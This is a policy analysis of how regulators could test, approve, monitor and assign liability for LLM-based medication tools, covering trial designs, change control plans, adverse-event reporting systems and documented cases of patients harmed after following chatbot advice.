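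A less sensitive tool can therefore protect more patients. In this table, the shares of right warnings that doctors act on are assumptions, chosen to show how fatigue could reverse the ranking:

| | 90% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 80% sensitivity, 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors flagged | 180 | 160 |
| Serious errors missed | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,470 | 196 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 11% | 45% |
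| Share of right warnings that doctors act on (assumed) | 20% | 70% |
| Serious errors corrected | 36 | 112 |

With the first tool, doctors would have to act on 62% of correct warnings to match the second. The company can reduce alert fatigue by interrupting doctors only for severe hazards and listing minor ones at the side of the screen. The regulator should then test the tool with those settings, since they change both its sensitivity and the number of warnings.

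### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on real prescriptions, but the people treating the patients don't see its output. The UK sandbox used this method, and the results for TORTUS support using it. One safety mechanism, which removes invented content, worked both offline and in real use. Another, which blocks attempts to manipulate the model, reduced drift from the intended purpose in offline tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users weren't trying to manipulate the model.

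Ten practices that each write 100 new prescriptions a day would reach 10,000 in ten working days. Checking them takes much longer, because pharmacists have to review the prescriptions the tool passed as well as those it flagged, or they would never find the errors it missed. In the example, the 8,350 prescriptions without a warning include 20 errors, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only two or three of them. The silent trial is much better for measuring false alarms, and the planted cases give a firmer figure for sensitivity.

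The trial can't be completely silent. If the tool flags a potentially fatal combination, a pharmacist outside the practice should check the warning the same day and phone the doctor if it is right.

### A trial with patients

A silent trial doesn't show how doctors respond to warnings, so the last step before full approval is a prospective trial in which doctors see them. The trial should randomize whole practices rather than individual patients, because a doctor who learns from a warning about one patient will remember it when treating the next.

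If 2% of prescriptions are seriously wrong and doctors correct half of the errors the tool flags, the rate falls to 1.1%. Detecting that fall takes about 3,000 prescriptions in each group, or perhaps 6,000 to allow for differences between practices. If one serious error in 50 leads to a hospital admission, a trial that measures admissions needs about 150,000 prescriptions in each group, even before allowing for those differences. Most regulators would have to accept errors as the main outcome and watch for harm later.

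The trial should also count good prescriptions that doctors changed because of a false alarm, and record how long doctors spend on each warning. In the British pilot, continuous monitoring of a radiology tool detected over-reliance at one of two hospitals. The causes included tiredness, time pressure, distraction and inexperience. The MHRA now says human oversight can weaken over a product's life, because people check less carefully as they come to trust the product.

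### Pass marks in a target product profile

A regulator that sets the pass marks after seeing the results will be tempted to fit them to the product. WHO's idea of a target product profile avoids this by fixing the requirements beforehand. WHO does not appear to have issued one for medication software. For this tool it might look like this, with purely illustrative figures:

| Requirement | Minimum |
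|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | 90% overall and at least 80% in each named group, including pregnancy and kidney disease |
| Deadliest combinations on a published list | Every one, through fixed rules |
| Warnings that interrupt the doctor | No more than 5 per 100 prescriptions |
| Same result on repeated and reworded cases | 98% |
| Missing or old kidney results | The tool reports the gap and gives no all-clear |
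| Local medicines | Recognises every drug on the approved list |

The tool with 85% specificity would fail this profile. To catch 90% of errors with five warnings per 100 prescriptions, it would need a specificity of nearly 97%. A health ministry without its own test centre can also write the profile's requirements into a purchasing contract.

### What regulators have tried

Britain's sandbox, the AI Airlock, is the closest existing equivalent to this procedure. Its pilot accepted five of 40 applicants, and four of the five finished. The next phase accepted seven of 51. None of the eleven products in MHRA's reports was a prescription checker. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies ran their own virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results, so the findings are better evidence of which methods are workable than of how safe the products are.

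In September 2026 a commission that MHRA had set up went further and recommended staged authorisation, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) explains that new models would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation based on their results. The government has not yet responded. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission also wants a remedy for software that makers themselves place in the lowest risk class, which may include some British dosing tools.

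The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly gathered advice so far. Its digital health advisory committee discussed generative AI in November 2024, and members and other participants sometimes disagreed about FDA's role, according to Craven's *Generative AI* (2024). FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that a year later the committee discussed mental health devices but not general chatbots. The committee has not devoted a meeting to medicines. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper comes closer to a test procedure. It proposes assessing a model's competence first on benchmarks and then with clinical confirmation, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

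The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the American, European, Canadian and Australian regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. Several support the steps above, including keeping training data separate from test data and assessing how well people and the software perform together. The principles are sound, but they set no pass marks and apply equally to software that reads scans and software that checks prescriptions.

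Ong and colleagues think the usual approach of supervising a device throughout its life is not enough for LLMs. They call for an international research effort to develop better tests, for more sandboxes, including some that span several countries, and for rules that tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment. It also warned that FDA might clear an LLM product because it resembled an older device without any machine learning. UpDoc's insulin app, which FDA compared with an older insulin program, has since raised much the same concern, though a fixed algorithm still chooses the dose.

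### Changing the model after approval

The company will want to replace its model within months. Requiring a new trial for every change would keep the approved version out of date, but if no change required one, the model in use would soon be one that no trial had tested.

The main compromise is a predetermined change control plan, under which the regulator approves certain future changes in advance. Congress gave FDA this power in 2022, and FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the tests each change must pass and the risks each could bring. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

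In the sandbox, the NHS drew up a detailed plan for managing changes to Safe Summarisation, an LLM tool that summarises hospital stays. Changes to the prompts, reference data, underlying model and monitoring each have their own trigger, required evidence and human sign-off. The plan blocks any new version that falls short of the set limits for invented content or completeness. A similar plan for the prescription checker would require rerunning all the planted cases and a short silent trial. It would reject any version that misses a deadly drug combination the old one caught, even if average performance improves.

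It is hard to decide in advance which changes are minor. Replacing a model with another from the same family may be routine, but switching to one that reasons differently may need a full reassessment. Changes outside the model can also be important. The MHRA reports that DeepX, a sandbox participant with a skin cancer tool, explored having clinicians confirm fewer of the tool's results over time. That could weaken the human check.

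Most companies also don't control the model they build on, and its developer may change it without a clear announcement. The company's contract with the developer should fix the model version or guarantee notice of changes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of master files for foundation models. A developer can use such a file to give FDA confidential information about its model once, and FDA can consult the file when other companies build devices on that model.

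British law doesn't yet provide for these plans. Draft regulations would introduce them, and are expected to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect from June 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. An approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, would have to accept the plan first. Devices in the lowest risk class have no approved body, so the provisions would not cover them. The manufacturer of a dosing tool in that class could therefore change the tool's model without any outside check.

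### Countries without the staff to test

The full procedure needs pharmacists, statisticians, software specialists and access to patient records. WHO says regulators in poorer countries are already overwhelmed by their work on medicines, and many could not carry out the procedure.

Richer countries have gaps too. In *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* (July 2026), Hans Kluge, WHO's regional director for Europe, said that 8% of countries in his region had a strategy for AI in health, while half had introduced chatbots for patients. The 8% represents four of the 50 countries that answered WHO's survey, and seven more were developing a strategy, according to Digital Watch's *WHO/Europe warns safeguards lag as AI use grows in health care*. This figure is a poor measure of countries' ability to test products, because an EU country without a strategy still has European device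 law, and a country with one may still lack the pharmacists to do the testing.

A country can save effort through reliance, which means using another regulator's assessment while remaining responsible for its own decision. Britain plans such a route for devices, probably from 2028. According to the law firm McDermott, a British reviewer of software would still check that differences between the two countries don't make the product less safe or effective, and that any plan for future changes is suitable.

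That check is especially important for medicines because prescriptions vary from place to place more than, for example, scans of broken wrists do. Dilacor has been a brand name for diltiazem in the United States and for digoxin, a very different heart drug, in Serbia. Rifampicin, a standard tuberculosis drug, speeds up the removal of many other medicines from the body, so patients taking it with the HIV drug dolutegravir usually need twice the normal dolutegravir dose. An American test set might contain hardly any such patients, while a clinic in southern Africa could see them every week. The tool may also depend on kidney results that a rural clinic doesn't have.

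The same tool would perform differently in places where serious prescribing errors are more or less common. If 6% of prescriptions were seriously wrong instead of 2%, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 28% of its warnings would be right. Doctors might trust it more, but it would miss 60 errors in every 10,000 prescriptions instead of 20.

A poorer country could reasonably rely on foreign tests of consistency, security and basic knowledge of drugs. It should repeat the tests that use local medicines and run a short silent trial of its own. A trial of a thousand prescriptions would include only about 20 serious errors, too few to estimate sensitivity usefully, but it would produce enough warnings to judge the false alarms. Neighbouring countries with similar medicines lists could share the planted cases and the cost of marking them.

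### Does testing delay useful tools?

The objection to this testing is that patients suffer while regulators carry it out. In a region with a million new prescriptions a year, the figures above imply that the tool would lead doctors to correct 9,000 serious errors. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a hospital admission, a year's delay would mean 180 admissions that the tool would have prevented. Workum and colleagues also argue that approving an LLM separately for each clinical purpose is impractical because the models have so many uses and change so often.

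The estimate of 180 admissions assumes that the tool works as hoped. The tool would also raise 147,000 false alarms a year. If doctors wrongly changed the treatment after 5% of them, and one change in 50 led to an admission, the tool would cause 147 admissions and nearly cancel its benefit. Nobody can know how often doctors would wrongly change treatment without watching them use the tool. The point about separate approvals is stronger for a general assistant than for this product, which has one purpose and can reuse the same test set for every new model.

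A medication tool arrives later if it has to pass a trial first. Supporters of regulation sometimes argue that it doesn't conflict with innovation, which may be true of AI in general. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), for example, calls the choice between the two a false dichotomy, since much innovation depends on institutions that people trust.

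A regulator could shorten the wait where mistakes are least dangerous. The planted cases and the silent trial might take a few months and expose patients to almost no risk from the tool. After that, the regulator could allow limited use in supervised practices, with fixed rules for the deadliest drug combinations, and run the prospective trial there. Denniston, who chaired the British commission that proposed staged authorisation, makes the related point in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* that people don't try to live in "absolute safety". According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a similar trade, accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Early release on those terms is reasonable for a tool that warns a doctor, provided the regulator would learn of the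 patients it harmed.

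## Reporting and tracing harm after release

Regulators learn about most harm from reports that patients, clinicians and companies send them. They generally collect reports about medicines and devices in separate systems. Both systems can easily miss the harm when a language model gives bad advice about a good drug.

### What each system can find

In pharmacovigilance, analysts look for harm from the drug itself, especially reactions that nobody knew about when it went on sale. They count how often reports link a drug with a reaction and compare this with the number expected by chance. WHO's international drug monitoring programme uses a measure called the information component:

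IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

*O* is the number of reports that name both the drug and the reaction. *E* is the number expected if the two were unrelated, which is the number of reports naming the drug times the number naming the reaction, divided by the total number of reports. A value clearly above zero is a reason to investigate.

Suppose a database holds 40 million reports, of which 400,000 name methotrexate and 80,000 name bone marrow failure. Chance alone would produce 800 reports with both. Methotrexate is a known cause, so assume there are 8,000, which gives an IC of 3.32. If a faulty program then causes 50 more cases and doctors report every one, the IC rises to 3.33. No analyst would notice the change, and the reaction is already on the drug's label.

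In device vigilance, investigators look for a fault in the product, such as a pump that runs too fast. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* explains that US hospitals, manufacturers and importers must report serious events, while individual professionals and patients may choose to. Under the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, British manufacturers must report an incident that might lead to death or serious deterioration in health if it happened again.

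AI Standards Hub's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*, a summary of MHRA's rules, says indirect harm, such as inappropriate treatment, is the most likely result of a software incident. AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Identifying adverse incidents for software as a medical device* also counts harm from users' mistakes, such as when a person enters the wrong value in a contraception app and becomes pregnant. British incident reporting for medical devices therefore covers a wrong dose from software, but only if the software is a medical device and someone suspects it played a part.

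### A weekly drug becomes a daily one

Suppose the woman who takes 15 mg of methotrexate every Monday spends three days in hospital with a broken wrist. An LLM drafts her discharge summary and changes "once weekly" to "once daily". A junior doctor signs it, her own doctor's practice copies the instruction, and a pharmacist supplies the tablets. Ten days later she is back in hospital with mouth ulcers, a fever and almost no white blood cells.

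The hospital pharmacist who reviews the patient's medicines will probably be the first to notice the error. She will see "daily" above the junior doctor's signature and conclude that the doctor made the mistake. She would have to see the unsigned draft, if the hospital kept it, to discover that software wrote the word.

Mandatory reports in the US go on Form 3500A. FDA (2025) tells reporters to enter a suspect drug in section C and a suspect device in section D, so a reporter can name both methotrexate and the discharge tool in one report. But a reporter who doesn't suspect the software will leave section D empty, and the report will look like one of an ordinary overdose.

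Section D has fields for the brand name, the model, lot, catalogue and serial numbers, and the unique device identifier, a code on the product. It has no separate field for the software version. US labelling rules require the identifier of downloadable software to include a version number, so a careful reporter could supply the version that way. But that number identifies the finished product and may not show which language model the product was using.

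A US hospital must tell the manufacturer if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and must also tell FDA if the patient died. But a tool that its maker sells only for summarising records is probably not a device, in which case these duties don't apply. The pharmacist could still send FDA a voluntary report, tick the box for a medication error and describe the software in her own words.

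In the UK, a single scheme takes reports about medicines and devices, including AI, according to MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme*, but it has separate forms. MHRA's January 2023 notice *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems* tells professionals to select "standalone software and medical device apps" to reach the software form. A pharmacist who sees the case as a methotrexate overdose will fill in the medicines form instead. If she chooses the software form, she may know only the tool's brand name. The European incident form for manufacturers has a field for the software version, so the supplier is better placed to provide it.

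Reporting device problems is good practice for British health services but not a legal duty, according to MHRA. Many hospitals are also unsure which tools are devices. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* reports that in 2025 NHS England thought generative AI that summarises consultations would probably qualify. MHRA's 2026 guidance leaves purely administrative scribes outside device law. By the same reasoning, the discharge tool would probably fall outside it too, even though its mistake nearly killed someone.

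In both countries the hospital investigates first. If the tool is a medical device, its manufacturer must investigate too, and the regulator can press the manufacturer for answers. England also has a national safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which studies how harm happens without assigning blame. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) announces an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals. The US has no equivalent body, so an inquiry into a tool that isn't a medical device might go no further than the hospital and the tool's supplier.

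There is some evidence that such investigations lead to action. HSSIB's predecessor examined the case of a child who received ten times the intended dose of an anticoagulant after errors in prescribing, dispensing and administration. It warned that electronic prescribing systems can introduce errors, and the MHRA then began working with the manufacturers to reduce these errors.

### What WHO's global database could record

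WHO's Programme for International Drug Monitoring has collected reports from national centres since 1968. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs its database, VigiBase. If the FDA or MHRA passed on the woman's case, VigiBase could record methotrexate, the daily dose, the bone marrow failure and a code for a medication error. In 2014, WHO published a guide for national centres on learning from medication errors, so the case would be within the programme's remit.

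The standard international format for these reports has no coded field for software that wrote or recommended the dose. A reporter could mention the software in the free-text description, but national centres don't always send that text to VigiBase.

A coded field for the tool could make the 50 cases visible. Suppose 200 of the 40 million reports named the tool, and 1% of all reports involved a drug taken at the wrong frequency. About two reports would have both by chance, so 50 would give an IC of 4.3. If only half the reporters named the tool, the IC would still be 4.1. But the field would be useless if the hospitals all blamed the doctors who signed instead of naming the tool.

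### Which version made the mistake

By the time the hospital contacts the supplier, the supplier may have changed the model twice. Running the woman's record through the tool again could easily produce the right answer, because the model has changed or because its output varies. Even with the original version, investigators who repeat the task 100 times have only an 18% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 500 runs. They would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance.

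Investigators therefore need records from the day itself:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Versions of the product and the underlying model | Which other patients had summaries from the same system |
| The prompt and settings | Whether the supplier's instructions caused the error |
| The patient data sent to the model | Whether "weekly" was missing before the model started |
| The unsigned draft | Whether the model or the doctor wrote "daily" |
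| The doctor's changes and time of signing | Whether anyone corrected other parts of the draft |

Zitu and colleagues recommend a similar audit trail, covering the model version, prompts, thresholds and any overrides, for researchers and regulators who monitor drug harm. The supplier usually holds at least some of these records, so a hospital that later sues the supplier may depend on it for evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of medico-legal problems, recommends that the contract set out access to logs, responsibility for updates, and each party's duty to notify the other of incidents.

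The EU's AI Act will require companies and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months once its high-risk rules apply to medical devices. That is long enough to trace a methotrexate overdose, which shows within weeks, but too short when a tool leaves a kidney test off a monitoring plan, because the damage may take years to appear. Keeping logs longer means storing more sensitive data, but hospitals already keep medical records for years, and logs from medication tools should probably be kept with them for as long.

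### Patients who acted on a chatbot's advice

The best-documented injury linked to a chatbot is a case of bromide poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt for three months with sodium bromide, which doctors once used as a sedative. He arrived in hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and developed hallucinations.

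The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not establish what answer he received. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide but contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but he may have phrased his question differently or ignored a warning.

In January 2026, the news site SFGate reported the death of a 19-year-old Californian from a combination of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant drug. For many months, he had been asking ChatGPT about drug doses. His mother found the conversations, which are good evidence of what the chatbot told him but can't show what he would have taken without it.

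Neither man was following a prescription. There are few published cases or official reports of patients harmed by following a language model's instructions for taking a prescribed medicine. Pulse reported in 2025 that the MHRA had searched its Yellow Card database and found no adverse incidents involving AI scribes.

A lack of incident reports is weak evidence of safety. In a 2006 review, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. If doctors reported 6% of scribe incidents, 20 incidents would still have a 29% chance of producing no reports, and zero reports would be compatible with nearly 50 incidents. The true reporting rate is probably lower because, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, many clinicians don't know that the Yellow Card scheme covers AI.

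US data on devices are also poor. *General Framework Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* examined adverse event reports for about 950 AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023, and found FDA's reporting system insufficient for judging the devices' safety and effectiveness. Few of those reports could concern language models, since UpDoc's insulin app did not get clearance until December 2025.

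Harm is even harder to trace when a patient follows a chatbot's advice at home. She can report it herself through the Yellow Card scheme, but she may have deleted the conversation and probably doesn't know which model answered her. Her doctor may never ask where she got the dose. In December 2025, the British commission on AI in healthcare discussed oversight of AI sold directly to consumers, according to the MHRA's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*.

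### Could audits find what reports miss?

WHO recommends independent audits after release, which don't depend on anyone suspecting the software. Auditors could compare discharge summaries with the hospital's medication charts and find the wrong frequency before it hurt a patient.

Auditors would have to focus on patients who take the drug in question, because a random sample could easily miss a rare error. Suppose one discharged patient in 200 takes methotrexate, and the tool wrongly writes "daily" for one in 500 of them. The error affects one summary in 100,000, so auditors who check 10,000 random summaries have only about a 10% chance of finding it. If they check 1,500 summaries for methotrexate patients, the chance is 95%. Several hospitals would have to pool their records to find that many, since it takes about 300,000 discharges. A simple program that compares the dosing frequency in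 every summary with the chart would be faster and could run all year.

Language models could also search clinical notes for harm that nobody reported. One system that Zitu and colleagues reviewed found 30% more cases of side effects from cancer immunotherapy than diagnosis codes did. In another test, GPT-4 had an F1 score of about 92% for recognising the names of medicines, but only 52–69% for adverse events. Neither method would identify the discharge tool as the cause, since a doctor's note about bone marrow failure is unlikely to mention the tool.

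Audits work best when a product's customer keeps records. For a public chatbot, auditors would need the developer's conversation logs, and even those wouldn't show what the patient took. WHO's audits are therefore a good way to address underreporting in hospitals, but they are poorly suited to patients at home.

### Who is liable

On 10 November 2026, WHO's European office addressed liability in a policy brief published by *Frontiers in Digital Health*. According to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026), complex AI can make it hard for patients to prove fault and causation. Nobody may be held accountable if it is also unclear whether manufacturers, professionals or organisations are responsible. The brief proposes measures to clarify those responsibilities and make it easier for patients to obtain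 redress.

The methotrexate case shows why assigning fault is difficult. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* suggests that the clinician may be mainly at fault for following an obviously implausible output, the supplier if the system fails despite proper use, and the hospital if it neglected testing, training or monitoring. All three could be at fault here. Any doctor who knows methotrexate would find a daily dose for arthritis implausible, the tool failed at its basic task, and the hospital may never have tested it on weekly medicines. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, stresses that courts must assess product defects, organisational failures and professional fault separately.

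EU law now covers part of this. Since the European Commission abandoned its AI Liability Directive, claims depend mainly on the revised Product Liability Directive and national fault rules, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains. The revised directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the patient has a plausible claim, and can presume a defect if the company refuses to do so. The directive doesn't settle what happens if the company never kept the draft.

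The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so many tools already in hospitals will stay under the 1985 directive. Lawyers have long disputed whether that directive applies to software. Claims against the doctor or hospital depend on national law, which varies. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* notes, for example, that Portugal has an AI strategy but no comprehensive liability law for AI, while Spain set up a supervisory agency early.

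Bad advice raises a further problem because information by itself is not a product under EU law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that a wrong dose is likewise only information. This argument is weak for the discharge tool, which exists to produce accurate summaries, but a court might take it more seriously for a general chatbot.

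Liability is especially unclear when patients act on AI advice with no clinician involved, and US courts are now considering such cases, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). In WHO's survey of its European Region, 86% of countries called this uncertainty the main barrier to adopting AI.

In the British MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), some respondents wanted the professional using the AI to be liable, others the healthcare provider and others the manufacturer. According to HTN, the commission later recommended that the health department bring organisations together to make sure patients can obtain redress, and that contracts set out each side's duties.

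Fear of liability can also discourage reporting, since a hospital's report about its own tool may become evidence against it. US law reduces this risk. According to FDA, patients generally can't use a hospital's mandatory device report in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew the report contained false information.

### One route for drugs and software

Many people who gave evidence to the British commission supported a centralised reporting system, according to Browne Jacobson. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) mentions underreporting and inconsistent reporting among the problems they raised. The commission's final recommendations include improving the Yellow Card scheme.

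FDA is already combining its databases. Its new Adverse Event Monitoring System has replaced its database for drug reports, and FDA planned to move device reports into the new system in May 2026. A shared database makes it easier to search for both kinds of report, but a search won't link the woman's overdose to the discharge tool if nobody mentioned the tool in a report.

A cheaper and probably more helpful change would be for regulators to add one question to the medicines form: did software recommend, write or check this dose? If the answer is yes, the reporter would name the product and, if possible, the version and date. This would work for chatbots and for tools that aren't devices. Some reporters would wrongly blame software, but drug reports also record suspicions rather than proof, and analysts are used to that.

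The main objection is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports to handle. The MHRA has encouraged GPs to report every suspected AI inaccuracy, and a reader of Pulse replied that AI notes are only a first draft. He wouldn't report himself for an error he caught when rereading his own notes, so he saw no reason to report the software. This is reasonable for one GP and one mistake, but the same software may be making that mistake in hundreds of practices, and some of those doctors will miss it.

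Suppliers could count these corrections automatically, so GPs wouldn't have to fill in forms. If doctors keep changing "daily" to "weekly" in a tool's drafts, the supplier can see the pattern before a patient takes an overdose. According to HTN, the British commission wants a process for manufacturers to report worsening performance and emerging risks, and fines for those that break the law. Some companies worry about the cost of more regulation, but a monthly count of corrected doses would be cheap because it would use logs that investigators need anyway.
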